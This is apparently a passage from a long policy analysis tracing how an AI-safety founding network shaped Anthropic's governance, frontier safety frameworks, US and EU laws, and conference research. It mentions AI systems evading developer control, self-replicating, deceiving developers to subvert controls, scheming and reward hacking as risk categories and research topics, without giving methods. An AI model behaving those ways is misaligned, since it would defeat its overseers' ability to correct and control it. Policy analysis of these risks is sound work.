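Anthropic justifies the founders' Class F share differently, describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Public investors could otherwise push the company to put profit first, and the share lets the founders resist them on matters the Trust doesn't control. The founders can use the same votes to resist anyone else, including people who think they are being reckless. They have more say over the company than any of the trustees who left, but this keeps Anthropic under the founding network's control only if they still belong to that network.

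Their control is not permanent. Founders can lose their place in Founder LLC if they leave the company or sell too many shares, and the Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the original seven remaining. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the Trust should become more powerful as the founders leave. Anthropic's board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. If the Trust lost its share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose.

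That purpose leaves a lot to the directors' judgement, and experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to humanity. Sarah Kreps, who runs a technology policy institute at Cornell, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". The Trust's past appointments can't show how its directors would vote then.

OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, and employees helped to reverse the decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat. They would also have the value of their stock to protect, and they now have a formal vote.

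## How did the network's risk frameworks become company policy and law?

People from the founding network wrote the first frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Within about two years, most leading AI companies had a similar document, and the European Union, California and New York had made rules based on the idea. The network clearly influenced these texts but has much less control over them. Companies and legislators kept most of its list of dangers but often weakened the provisions that would require companies to halt development or deployment.

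### How an if-then commitment works

A frontier safety framework is based on an if-then rule. If tests show that a model has a specific dangerous capability, the company must have a specific safeguard in place before going further. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can accept the same rule, because it places no major burden on the company until a test finds the capability.

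ARC Evals, the testing team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, set out the idea in September 2023, shortly before it became the independent group METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The developer would have to withhold the model even from its own staff if it couldn't prevent that misuse, and avoid developing more such models until its security was good enough to protect the weights.

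The other example was "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that an AI system could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with unfamiliar obstacles. ARC Evals thought such a system might be impractical to shut down, even if only a few humans supported it.

A good policy would have five parts: limits (which capabilities are too dangerous), protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The most important was the response, which would require a developer to be ready to pause if it passed a limit and couldn't quickly improve its protections.

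Most of the people behind the proposal belonged to the founding network. ARC Evals credited Christiano, then a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, with much of the intellectual content and thanked Holden Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, for help with framing. But not everyone in the network agreed. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), a LessWrong index page, lists both "RSPs are pauses done right" and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". The second post argued that established industries already had stricter ways of managing risk. ARC Evals changed its text in October 2023 after readers worried that it was offering voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, which it denied.

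### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals' post, and credited ARC Evals with inspiring it. According to AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)?*, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the American government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its central promise, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic described the lower levels in detail but left the higher ones mostly undefined.

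OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. Aleksander Madry, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor who had built his career outside the founding network, led the team responsible. The framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, "model autonomy" and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored "high" after safeguards, and not to keep developing one that still scored "critical". The limit on persuasion was new, as ARC Evals had not proposed one.

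Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out in May 2024 and covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the automation of machine learning research. Allan Dafoe, who had founded the research group that became GovAI at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote its announcement with two co-authors. DeepMind renamed the limits "critical capability levels" but kept the basic rule.

In a later policy review, Anthropic (2026) claims to have encouraged OpenAI and DeepMind to adopt their frameworks "within a few months". DeepMind took eight months. Governments were also encouraging companies to adopt such policies. In July 2023, AI companies had already promised the White House that they would test for self-replication. ARC Evals' post mentions that a California state senator and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, were also discussing responsible scaling. Before Britain's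 AI summit that November, ministers asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. Anthropic's example probably helped, but OpenAI and DeepMind would have faced some pressure to write a framework anyway.

### The Seoul commitments and the EU Code

The idea spread well beyond the network in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul. The signatories included Samsung, IBM and China's Zhipu. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

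Those two promises closely match the limits and the response in ARC Evals' proposal. But the commitments let each company choose its own dangers and thresholds, and gave nobody the power to punish a company that ignored them. Companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Companies with no ties to effective altruism wrote frameworks because two governments had asked them to.

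The European Union went further. Its AI Act already placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and its Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how to meet those duties. The European Commission chose independent experts to lead the drafting, and about a thousand organisations and individuals could comment. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on company governance. People from the network took part, including Markus Anderljung of GovAI, one of Schaake's vice-chairs, but the chairs were outsiders.

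A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must write a framework, define levels of risk, and not go ahead with a model if the risk is unacceptable. The chapter keeps more of ARC Evals' design than any other official text. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act.

### California and New York

California's first attempt to legislate was SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a state senator, proposed in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to keep the ability to shut their models down. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic obtained amendments that weakened it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

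Newsom then asked a group of experts for a report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the group with the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits their report with the approach California adopted in SB 53. The state relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Trust only in 2026, so his membership can't explain the report.

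Wiener also wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. One of its three sponsors was the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead had run the FTX Future Fund. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it. The largest developers must now publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds and safeguards, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or require anyone to pause.

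California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own if-then rules. This fits the law's purpose, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as producing evidence to guide later policy. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance document for such laws. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses SB 53's definition elsewhere.

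New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the bill closer to California's law.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the companies' frameworks "a foundation" for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules, and Anthropic says much the same. Both have a stake in this claim, since GovAI grew out of the founding network and Anthropic wants credit for its policy. But the wording of the laws supports it. They include a duty to publish a framework, which a legislator who had never heard of the companies' frameworks would have been unlikely to invent.

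### The bills in Congress

By December 2026 no comparable federal law had passed, but California's text had reached Congress. Roll Call reported in June on a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of that draft in July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

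The new bill borrows heavily from California's SB 53. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, it defines catastrophic risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property, the same figures California uses. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists the incidents that companies would have to report, including a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a designed evaluation, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". California's law describes the same incident in nearly the same words.

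The bill's enforcement powers go beyond California's. An official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and, according to BillTrack50, licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually assess the largest developers. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. ARC Evals' 2023 proposal left that decision to the developer, although the organization hoped that regulation would follow.

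The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws that impose new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Congress would thus use California's definitions to limit what California can do next. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, now favours this general approach. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes OpenAI's June blueprint as "reverse federalism", in which Washington writes recent and pending state laws into federal law. In September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported the company's support for outside audits. A company can follow one set of federal rules more easily than fifty sets of state rules, so OpenAI's support doesn't necessarily mean that it now shares the network's view of the risks.

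Senators were drafting their own version, which would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar rejected the conditional approach and proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

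### Following "loss of control" through the texts

The fear of losing control of an AI system is the best idea to trace through these documents because it is most closely associated with the founding network. Governments worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks long before AI safety institutes existed.

| Text | Who wrote or sponsored it | Words about control |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals' proposal, September 2023 | Christiano and colleagues | "autonomous replication and adaptation" |
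| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | The White House | "evasion of human control or oversight" |
| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | Madry's team | "model autonomy" |
| Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 | DeepMind staff, including Dafoe | "autonomy" |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "autonomous replication and adaptation" |
| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | Bores and Gounardes | "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" |
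| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Independent experts | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Wiener and three sponsoring groups | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| Anthropic's version 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic | "sabotage leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of catastrophe |
| FRONTIER Act summary, July 2026 | Trahan's office | "loss of control" |

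The Seoul row is the clearest sign of influence. A day after the companies made their commitments, which didn't name particular dangers, ministers issued their own statement, supported by 27 governments. It contained a technical phrase that came from a small testing team in Berkeley eight months earlier.

Five months later, in October 2024, Anthropic downgraded the replication threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing but no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of its policy. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that the capabilities it first had in mind did not call for such strict protection. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it moved self-replication to a list of subjects for further research, but the ministers did not revise their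 statement.

The concept's purpose also changed. ARC Evals wanted developers to look for a capability and act before it caused harm. SB 53 still calls for developers to assess the risk in advance, but requires them to report loss of control to the state only when it has caused death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act's summary doesn't include this condition, so the federal version might require earlier warnings.

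Many of the texts also set a threshold for the computing used to train a model, an idea that didn't come from ARC Evals. Biden's order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10^25, a tenth as much, so its rules also cover smaller models.

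### What the frameworks leave out

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, find that the companies' frameworks have different names and structures but converge on CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control as the catastrophes to prevent. Most have no threshold for racial discrimination, so a model could work much worse for Black users in housing, hiring or criminal justice without triggering any of their safeguards.

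Silva and Oduro note two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory review by an independent AI ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. Neither company came out of the founding network, but neither did most of the companies that left discrimination out, so a lack of ties to the network doesn't by itself explain the difference.

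The EU Code, which was drafted through a public process, also dropped discrimination from its main list of risks. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. The final version requires every signatory to assess the other three and harmful manipulation. Companies must still consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. OpenAI had dropped persuasion, a risk related to manipulation, from its own framework three months before the Code required signatories to assess manipulation.

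Companies can reply that discrimination belongs in other policies, as Anthropic does in version 3.4 of its framework, which points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Discrimination also has no obvious capability threshold, because even a weak model can discriminate. But an if-then framework could still include a rule such as "if error rates differ between racial groups by more than a set amount, then nobody may use the model for hiring". Leaving it out is a choice about which harms are bad enough to stop a release. Silva and Oduro object that companies made this choice through "internal design rather than democratic deliberation". That is plainly true of the first frameworks, but less true of SB 53, which an elected legislature passed with much the same list of harms.

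### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic said that tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that Washington had turned against regulation, and that no company could put the highest safeguards in place alone. On the last point, it cited RAND's judgment that defending a model's weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

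The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its promises to delay now depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

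Neither promise applies in a close race with careless rivals, the situation safety advocates fear most. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

People inside the network reacted angrily. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* insisted that Anthropic had clearly presented the original policy as unconditional.

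ARC Evals had allowed for something like this from the start. Its 2023 proposal said that a developer could write in an exception and keep going if its rivals' scaling was too dangerous and it had tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities explicitly that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic kept the flexibility but replaced this admission with regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic is the company closest to the network, but it made this change ten months after OpenAI had given itself similar flexibility.

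### The first big "if" comes true

In November 2026 Anthropic reached its threshold for automated AI research, which is meant to identify when AI systems start to speed up their own improvement dramatically. One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, if progress normally makes AI training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9), because two years' progress would fit into one.

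*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reconstructs how Anthropic reached that point. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had read the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

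Anthropic had also adjusted this threshold twice that year. In April it clarified that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. On 8 July it added that the threshold would not apply if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Both times, Anthropic settled an ambiguity by choosing the reading that was harder to meet, and the second change came a week before the date that METR singled out. Anthropic may well have had good reasons, and it later declared the threshold met, but the changes show that a company that writes its own limits can move them as it gets close.

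Once the threshold is met, the policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour and externally reviewed reports. It calls for a pause only if one of the promises about competitors applies.

Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November its chief executive said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, and that it would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the start of its next major training run by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) presents these steps as a voluntary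 start on laws he wants, including audits, outside evaluators embedded in the companies and limits on the speed of AI progress.

He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times the 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even a much larger slowdown would not be enough, and writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the inadequacy of the offer "very nearly makes me speechless". The company had promised to pause under a written rule, but this pause was at its chief executive's discretion, and so was the decision to resume.

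### Does the spread amount to control?

One way to test the network's influence is to set aside what others would probably have supplied without it. Biosecurity experts and defence ministries would have raised germ weapons and cyberattacks. The frameworks also borrow their engineering. Besides the biosafety levels, Anthropic's 2024 revision drew on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, which operators in fields such as nuclear power and aviation have long had to make. "Acceptable" risk, which appears in both Anthropic's old policy and the definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is ordinary engineering language.

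That leaves loss of control, automated AI research and the practice of tying them to tests. Governments might eventually have arrived at these on their own, but not in 2023 or in ARC Evals' words. Some of the apparently separate sources also have ties to the network. Open Philanthropy has funded biosecurity for about as long as AI safety. It also helped to fund Sella Nevo's centre at RAND, and Nevo led RAND's work on protecting model weights.

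The network clearly set much of the agenda, but control would also require some power over what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and others hold most of that power.

| Text | Who sets the thresholds | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic, which promised to pause |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company | Each company, which promised to stop in the extreme |
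| EU Code and AI Act, 2025 | Each company, for four required risks and any others it finds | The company or the European Commission |
| SB 53, 2025 | Each company | The company |
| Anthropic's version 3.4, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, with promises that depend on rivals |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Each company, above a federal minimum | The company or the commerce secretary |

Anthropic's rows are arguably an exception, because its founders came through the network. But the people who proposed the original rule couldn't stop Anthropic from rewriting it, and many of them objected when it did.

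A second test of the network's control over the agenda is whether others follow when it changes its mind. OpenAI downgraded self-replication after Anthropic did. But Anthropic has also given up its unconditional promise to hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable, while the EU still expects signatories of its Code to hold back such a model. The network's newer demands have had somewhat more success. According to Amodei, a White House accord has endorsed steps similar to embedded evaluators. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. But both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would override state laws.

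The network may have more influence over how officials apply these laws than over what the laws say. *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, has thirteen authors, of whom two worked at GovAI and another two have since joined Coefficient Giving. One author, Marta Ziosi, was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU Code. Another, Michael Chen, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires.

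If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department will have to license organisations to verify the companies' frameworks. METR has already reviewed Anthropic's confidential risk report, and few other groups have comparable experience. The department could license accounting firms, engineering inspectors or university laboratories, but they would need time to learn the work. Until then, many of the people checking the frameworks would come from the network that invented them.

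## Does published research still follow the founders' agenda?

The founding network's main fears now appear in company policies and laws, but very few safety papers at the main machine learning conferences deal with biological weapons, scheming AI systems or loss of control. Many more use methods that people from the network helped to develop. Two large counts of conference papers support the claim about topics and partly support the claim about methods. Neither count recorded who funded the work or how its authors entered the field, so nobody yet knows how much of this research the network influences.

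### How a small community spread its ideas

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) examines four of the network's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. It concludes that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to the distant future) and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

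In their account, recruitment and research reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decides to spend a career on the risks from AI. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings. Shazeda Ahmed told the philosophy podcast Overthink (transcript on Podchaser) that the community wasn't very big in 2022 but had plenty of money. Its members posted research without peer review and built on one another's work very quickly.

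Ahmed and colleagues expect the community to keep its voice in debates about AI because its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, summarises their main worries as heavy reliance on trust and reputation, a risk of intellectual monoculture, and a small group's outsized influence on policy.

The study explains how a small group could influence a field, but it doesn't measure how much influence the group gained. The team started with the FTX Future Fund's grants, so it began with people the network had already reached. Some of them hadn't adopted the network's ideas. In Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed describes computer science professors who used the fund's money to get out of teaching for a semester and saw it as "just a grant that I got from somewhere".

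The study also came before most of the academic literature. Silva and Oduro later counted 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and 85% of them appeared in the last two years of that period.

### The divide between safety and ethics

Many of the network's critics work in AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is held accountable for. AI ethics researchers tend to blame the institutions that build and use a system as well as the system itself. They often argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already hurting. Safety researchers reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague for engineers to act on.

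Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They classified the 2,874 papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, the 2,959 with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the 609 with both as mixed. They classified each author in the same way, using the keywords from all of that author's papers.

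The main result is expressed as homophily, the share of collaborations that join two people from the same camp. For example, four safety researchers and four ethics researchers can form 28 pairs, 12 within a camp and 16 across camps. If every pair wrote a paper together, homophily would be 12/28, or 43%. If all 12 same-camp pairs wrote together but only three cross-camp pairs did, it would be 12/15, or 80%.

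Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were within one camp (homophily). Their percentages imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were within safety, 36 were within ethics and 17 were between the two. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to camp, only about 51 would have been within one, so the divide is much too large to be chance.

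But the headline figure leaves out that just over half of those 4,564 authors (51%) worked on both subjects. The published percentages are exactly consistent with a calculation that used only two groups, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either dropped the authors who worked on both or assigned each of them to the nearer group.

Their claim that the links between the camps are fragile is weaker. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of those links. The supporting table covers authors instead of papers, and shows that the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors who connect researchers throughout the network, whatever their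 subject.

Their figures on distance also show a less stark divide than their word "schism" suggests. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. That is below the 21.5% they would expect if the labels made no difference, but above the 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers.

None of this shows that effective altruists control safety research. Chemists seldom write papers with economists, but that doesn't mean one movement runs chemistry. Roytburg and Miller recorded no funders and no ties to the network, and their safety keywords included general terms such as "testing", "validation" and "interpretability". Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of these safety papers in their own collection and classed only 27% of them as safety. They put 63% under general reliability or ordinary machine learning, so much of the apparent safety camp is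 people making software work properly. Learning anything about the network would require repeating the calculation within safety research, comparing authors who had network money or training with authors who had neither.

### What the safety papers are about

Silva and Oduro used a narrower definition of safety, close to the one in company frameworks. They collected 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences and used language models to classify each one from its title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and their share of the total stayed fairly steady, although it fell at the machine learning and language conferences. This is some evidence against the complaint that safety crowds out ethics in publishing, but paper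 counts don't measure where the money and public attention went.

Three subjects account for 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended). Only 28 papers in six years, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or AI control (limiting the harm from a model that may be working against its developers). Silva and Oduro were surprised to find so few, given how central catastrophe is to the movement's public case.

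Whether published research still follows the founders' agenda depends on which agenda is meant, because the founders had at least two. MIRI worked on "agent foundations", a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose. Then in 2016 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed five practical problems to study through experiments. One was reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Another was scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when people can't check all of its work.

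Agent foundations, the founders' oldest line of research, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers rose slightly, from six to eight, but the rest of the field grew much faster.

Research that follows the more practical agenda is harder to count because some of its methods have become standard tools. The table starts with the subjects closest to the network's concerns and adds others in steps.

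| What counts as the founders' agenda | Papers, 2020 to 2025 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, AI control | 28 | 1.3% |
| The same, plus scalable oversight, agent foundations, and models trained to misbehave for study | 181 | 8.3% |
| The same, plus alignment training | 579 | 26.5% |
| The same, plus interpretability | 1,340 | 61.4% |

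The same data can be used to claim that 1% of safety research follows the founders' agenda or that 61% does. I put the most weight on the 8% figure because the subjects it covers have few uses outside the network's concerns, whereas a company would want alignment training for any chatbot it hoped to sell.

The 28 papers are certainly an undercount. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the conferences' special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where the capability tests that Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals encouraged would naturally appear. They counted each paper under one main subject, so a paper on reading a model's internal states to catch it lying could count only as interpretability. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside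 academia, and much of that work would never reach a conference's main programme. Even tripling the 28 would bring them to only 4% of the total. The main programmes are also a fair place to look for the network's power over the agenda, because many people who publish there don't need its money.

Silva and Oduro instead argue that AI safety inherited a narrow idea of whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none makes it central. They concede that this is partly a result of their definitions, which classify most work on social bias as ethics. But they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, however they were classified, and only three described the harm in the language of safety.

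Several papers found that toxic-language filters, hate-speech detectors and alignment training harmed some of the people they were meant to protect, especially speakers of African American English. These papers were presented as ethics research, so a safety researcher who reads only safety papers could miss evidence that a safety method does harm.

It is less clear that the founders are to blame. The four big machine learning conferences published just 30 papers focused on race in six years, out of 3,307 on safety or ethics. Researchers there mostly score models on automated tests, and that habit could explain the neglect of race even if effective altruism had no influence. Catastrophic risk is also nearly absent from this research, and one would expect more papers on it if the founders' outlook dominated.

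### Outgrown, or unnamed?

These counts could mean that the field has moved beyond its founders' agenda and most of its researchers now treat safety as an ordinary engineering problem, or that these researchers are working on the founders' problems without naming them.

The timing of the growth in safety research suggests that the field has outgrown its founders. Safety's share of papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024, soon after chatbots became mass-market products. Work on attacking, testing and constraining models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, and companies with millions of customers need that work whatever they think about extinction. The number of safety papers increased eightfold between 2023 and 2025, although Open Philanthropy had sharply cut its technical grants outside evaluations by 2024. Grants can take two years or more to produce papers, so some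 of the growth may come from generous grants made in 2022, but the network's money seems unlikely to explain most of it.

However, conference abstracts are a poor guide to why people do their research. Silva and Oduro found that 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm, so a paper that doesn't mention catastrophe may just be following the custom of the field. Interviews can reveal more. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts how AI might lead to catastrophe and which research would help most. Many held the traditional view that AI systems could take over, though the interviewer found more disagreement than expected. A researcher with that view could still write an interpretability paper that never mentions it.

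The same method can also serve both purposes. Training that stops a chatbot from helping with fraud may also stop it from helping with a biological weapon. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly argues that a focus on future catastrophes ignores their continuity with lesser harms. If so, many papers fit both readings, and it makes more sense to judge the research by subject. Red-teaming no longer seems to depend on the founders, since firms would pay for it anyway, while scalable oversight seems closer to the problem the founders posed and still goes by its original name.

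Funding acknowledgements would help to settle the rest. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (2025) shows that researchers can sort AI papers by funder and compare what they cite. Doing the same for Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund would show what share of safety papers the network pays for. Comparing the subjects of those papers with those of papers that had other funding would reveal more. If the two groups study different things, the network is paying to have its own agenda studied. If they study the same things, either its ideas have spread or it is paying for work that would have happened anyway, and the dates might show which. Acknowledgements miss some support, such as free computing or a salary from a company whose founders belong to the network.

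Citations of the founding texts would be easier to count but harder to interpret. Christiano was the lead author of an influential 2017 paper on training AI systems from human preferences. Thousands of engineers now use such methods because they work, so a citation of that paper may show only that a researcher found the method useful. Citing *Superintelligence* or *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to explain the choice of a research problem would be stronger evidence of the founders' influence.

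Matching authors' names against the alumni of training programmes such as MATS would test the network's influence through people, but a rough calculation already limits how large that influence could be. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, and much of that growth came from active recruitment and training. Roytburg and Miller's collection has 9,634 authors who wrote only about safety. If a thousand full-time specialists had all published at those conferences, they would make up about 10% of these authors. If only 27% of the 9,634 worked on safety in the narrower sense, as the matched papers suggest, the specialists could make up as much as 38% of that smaller group. The true share is probably lower, because many specialists work on policy or never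 publish at conferences. But even a minority of authors could have a large effect on what the others study, because a senior researcher can choose the subject for a whole team.

AI control is a clearer test because it is recent and closely tied to the network. Researchers at Redwood Research, one of Coefficient Giving's largest grantees, helped develop it. Only two main-programme papers up to 2025 were mainly about AI control. If authors who take no money from the network publish many more in 2026 and 2027, the network can still set the agenda for people who don't depend on it.

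## How much influence does the network have in Washington?

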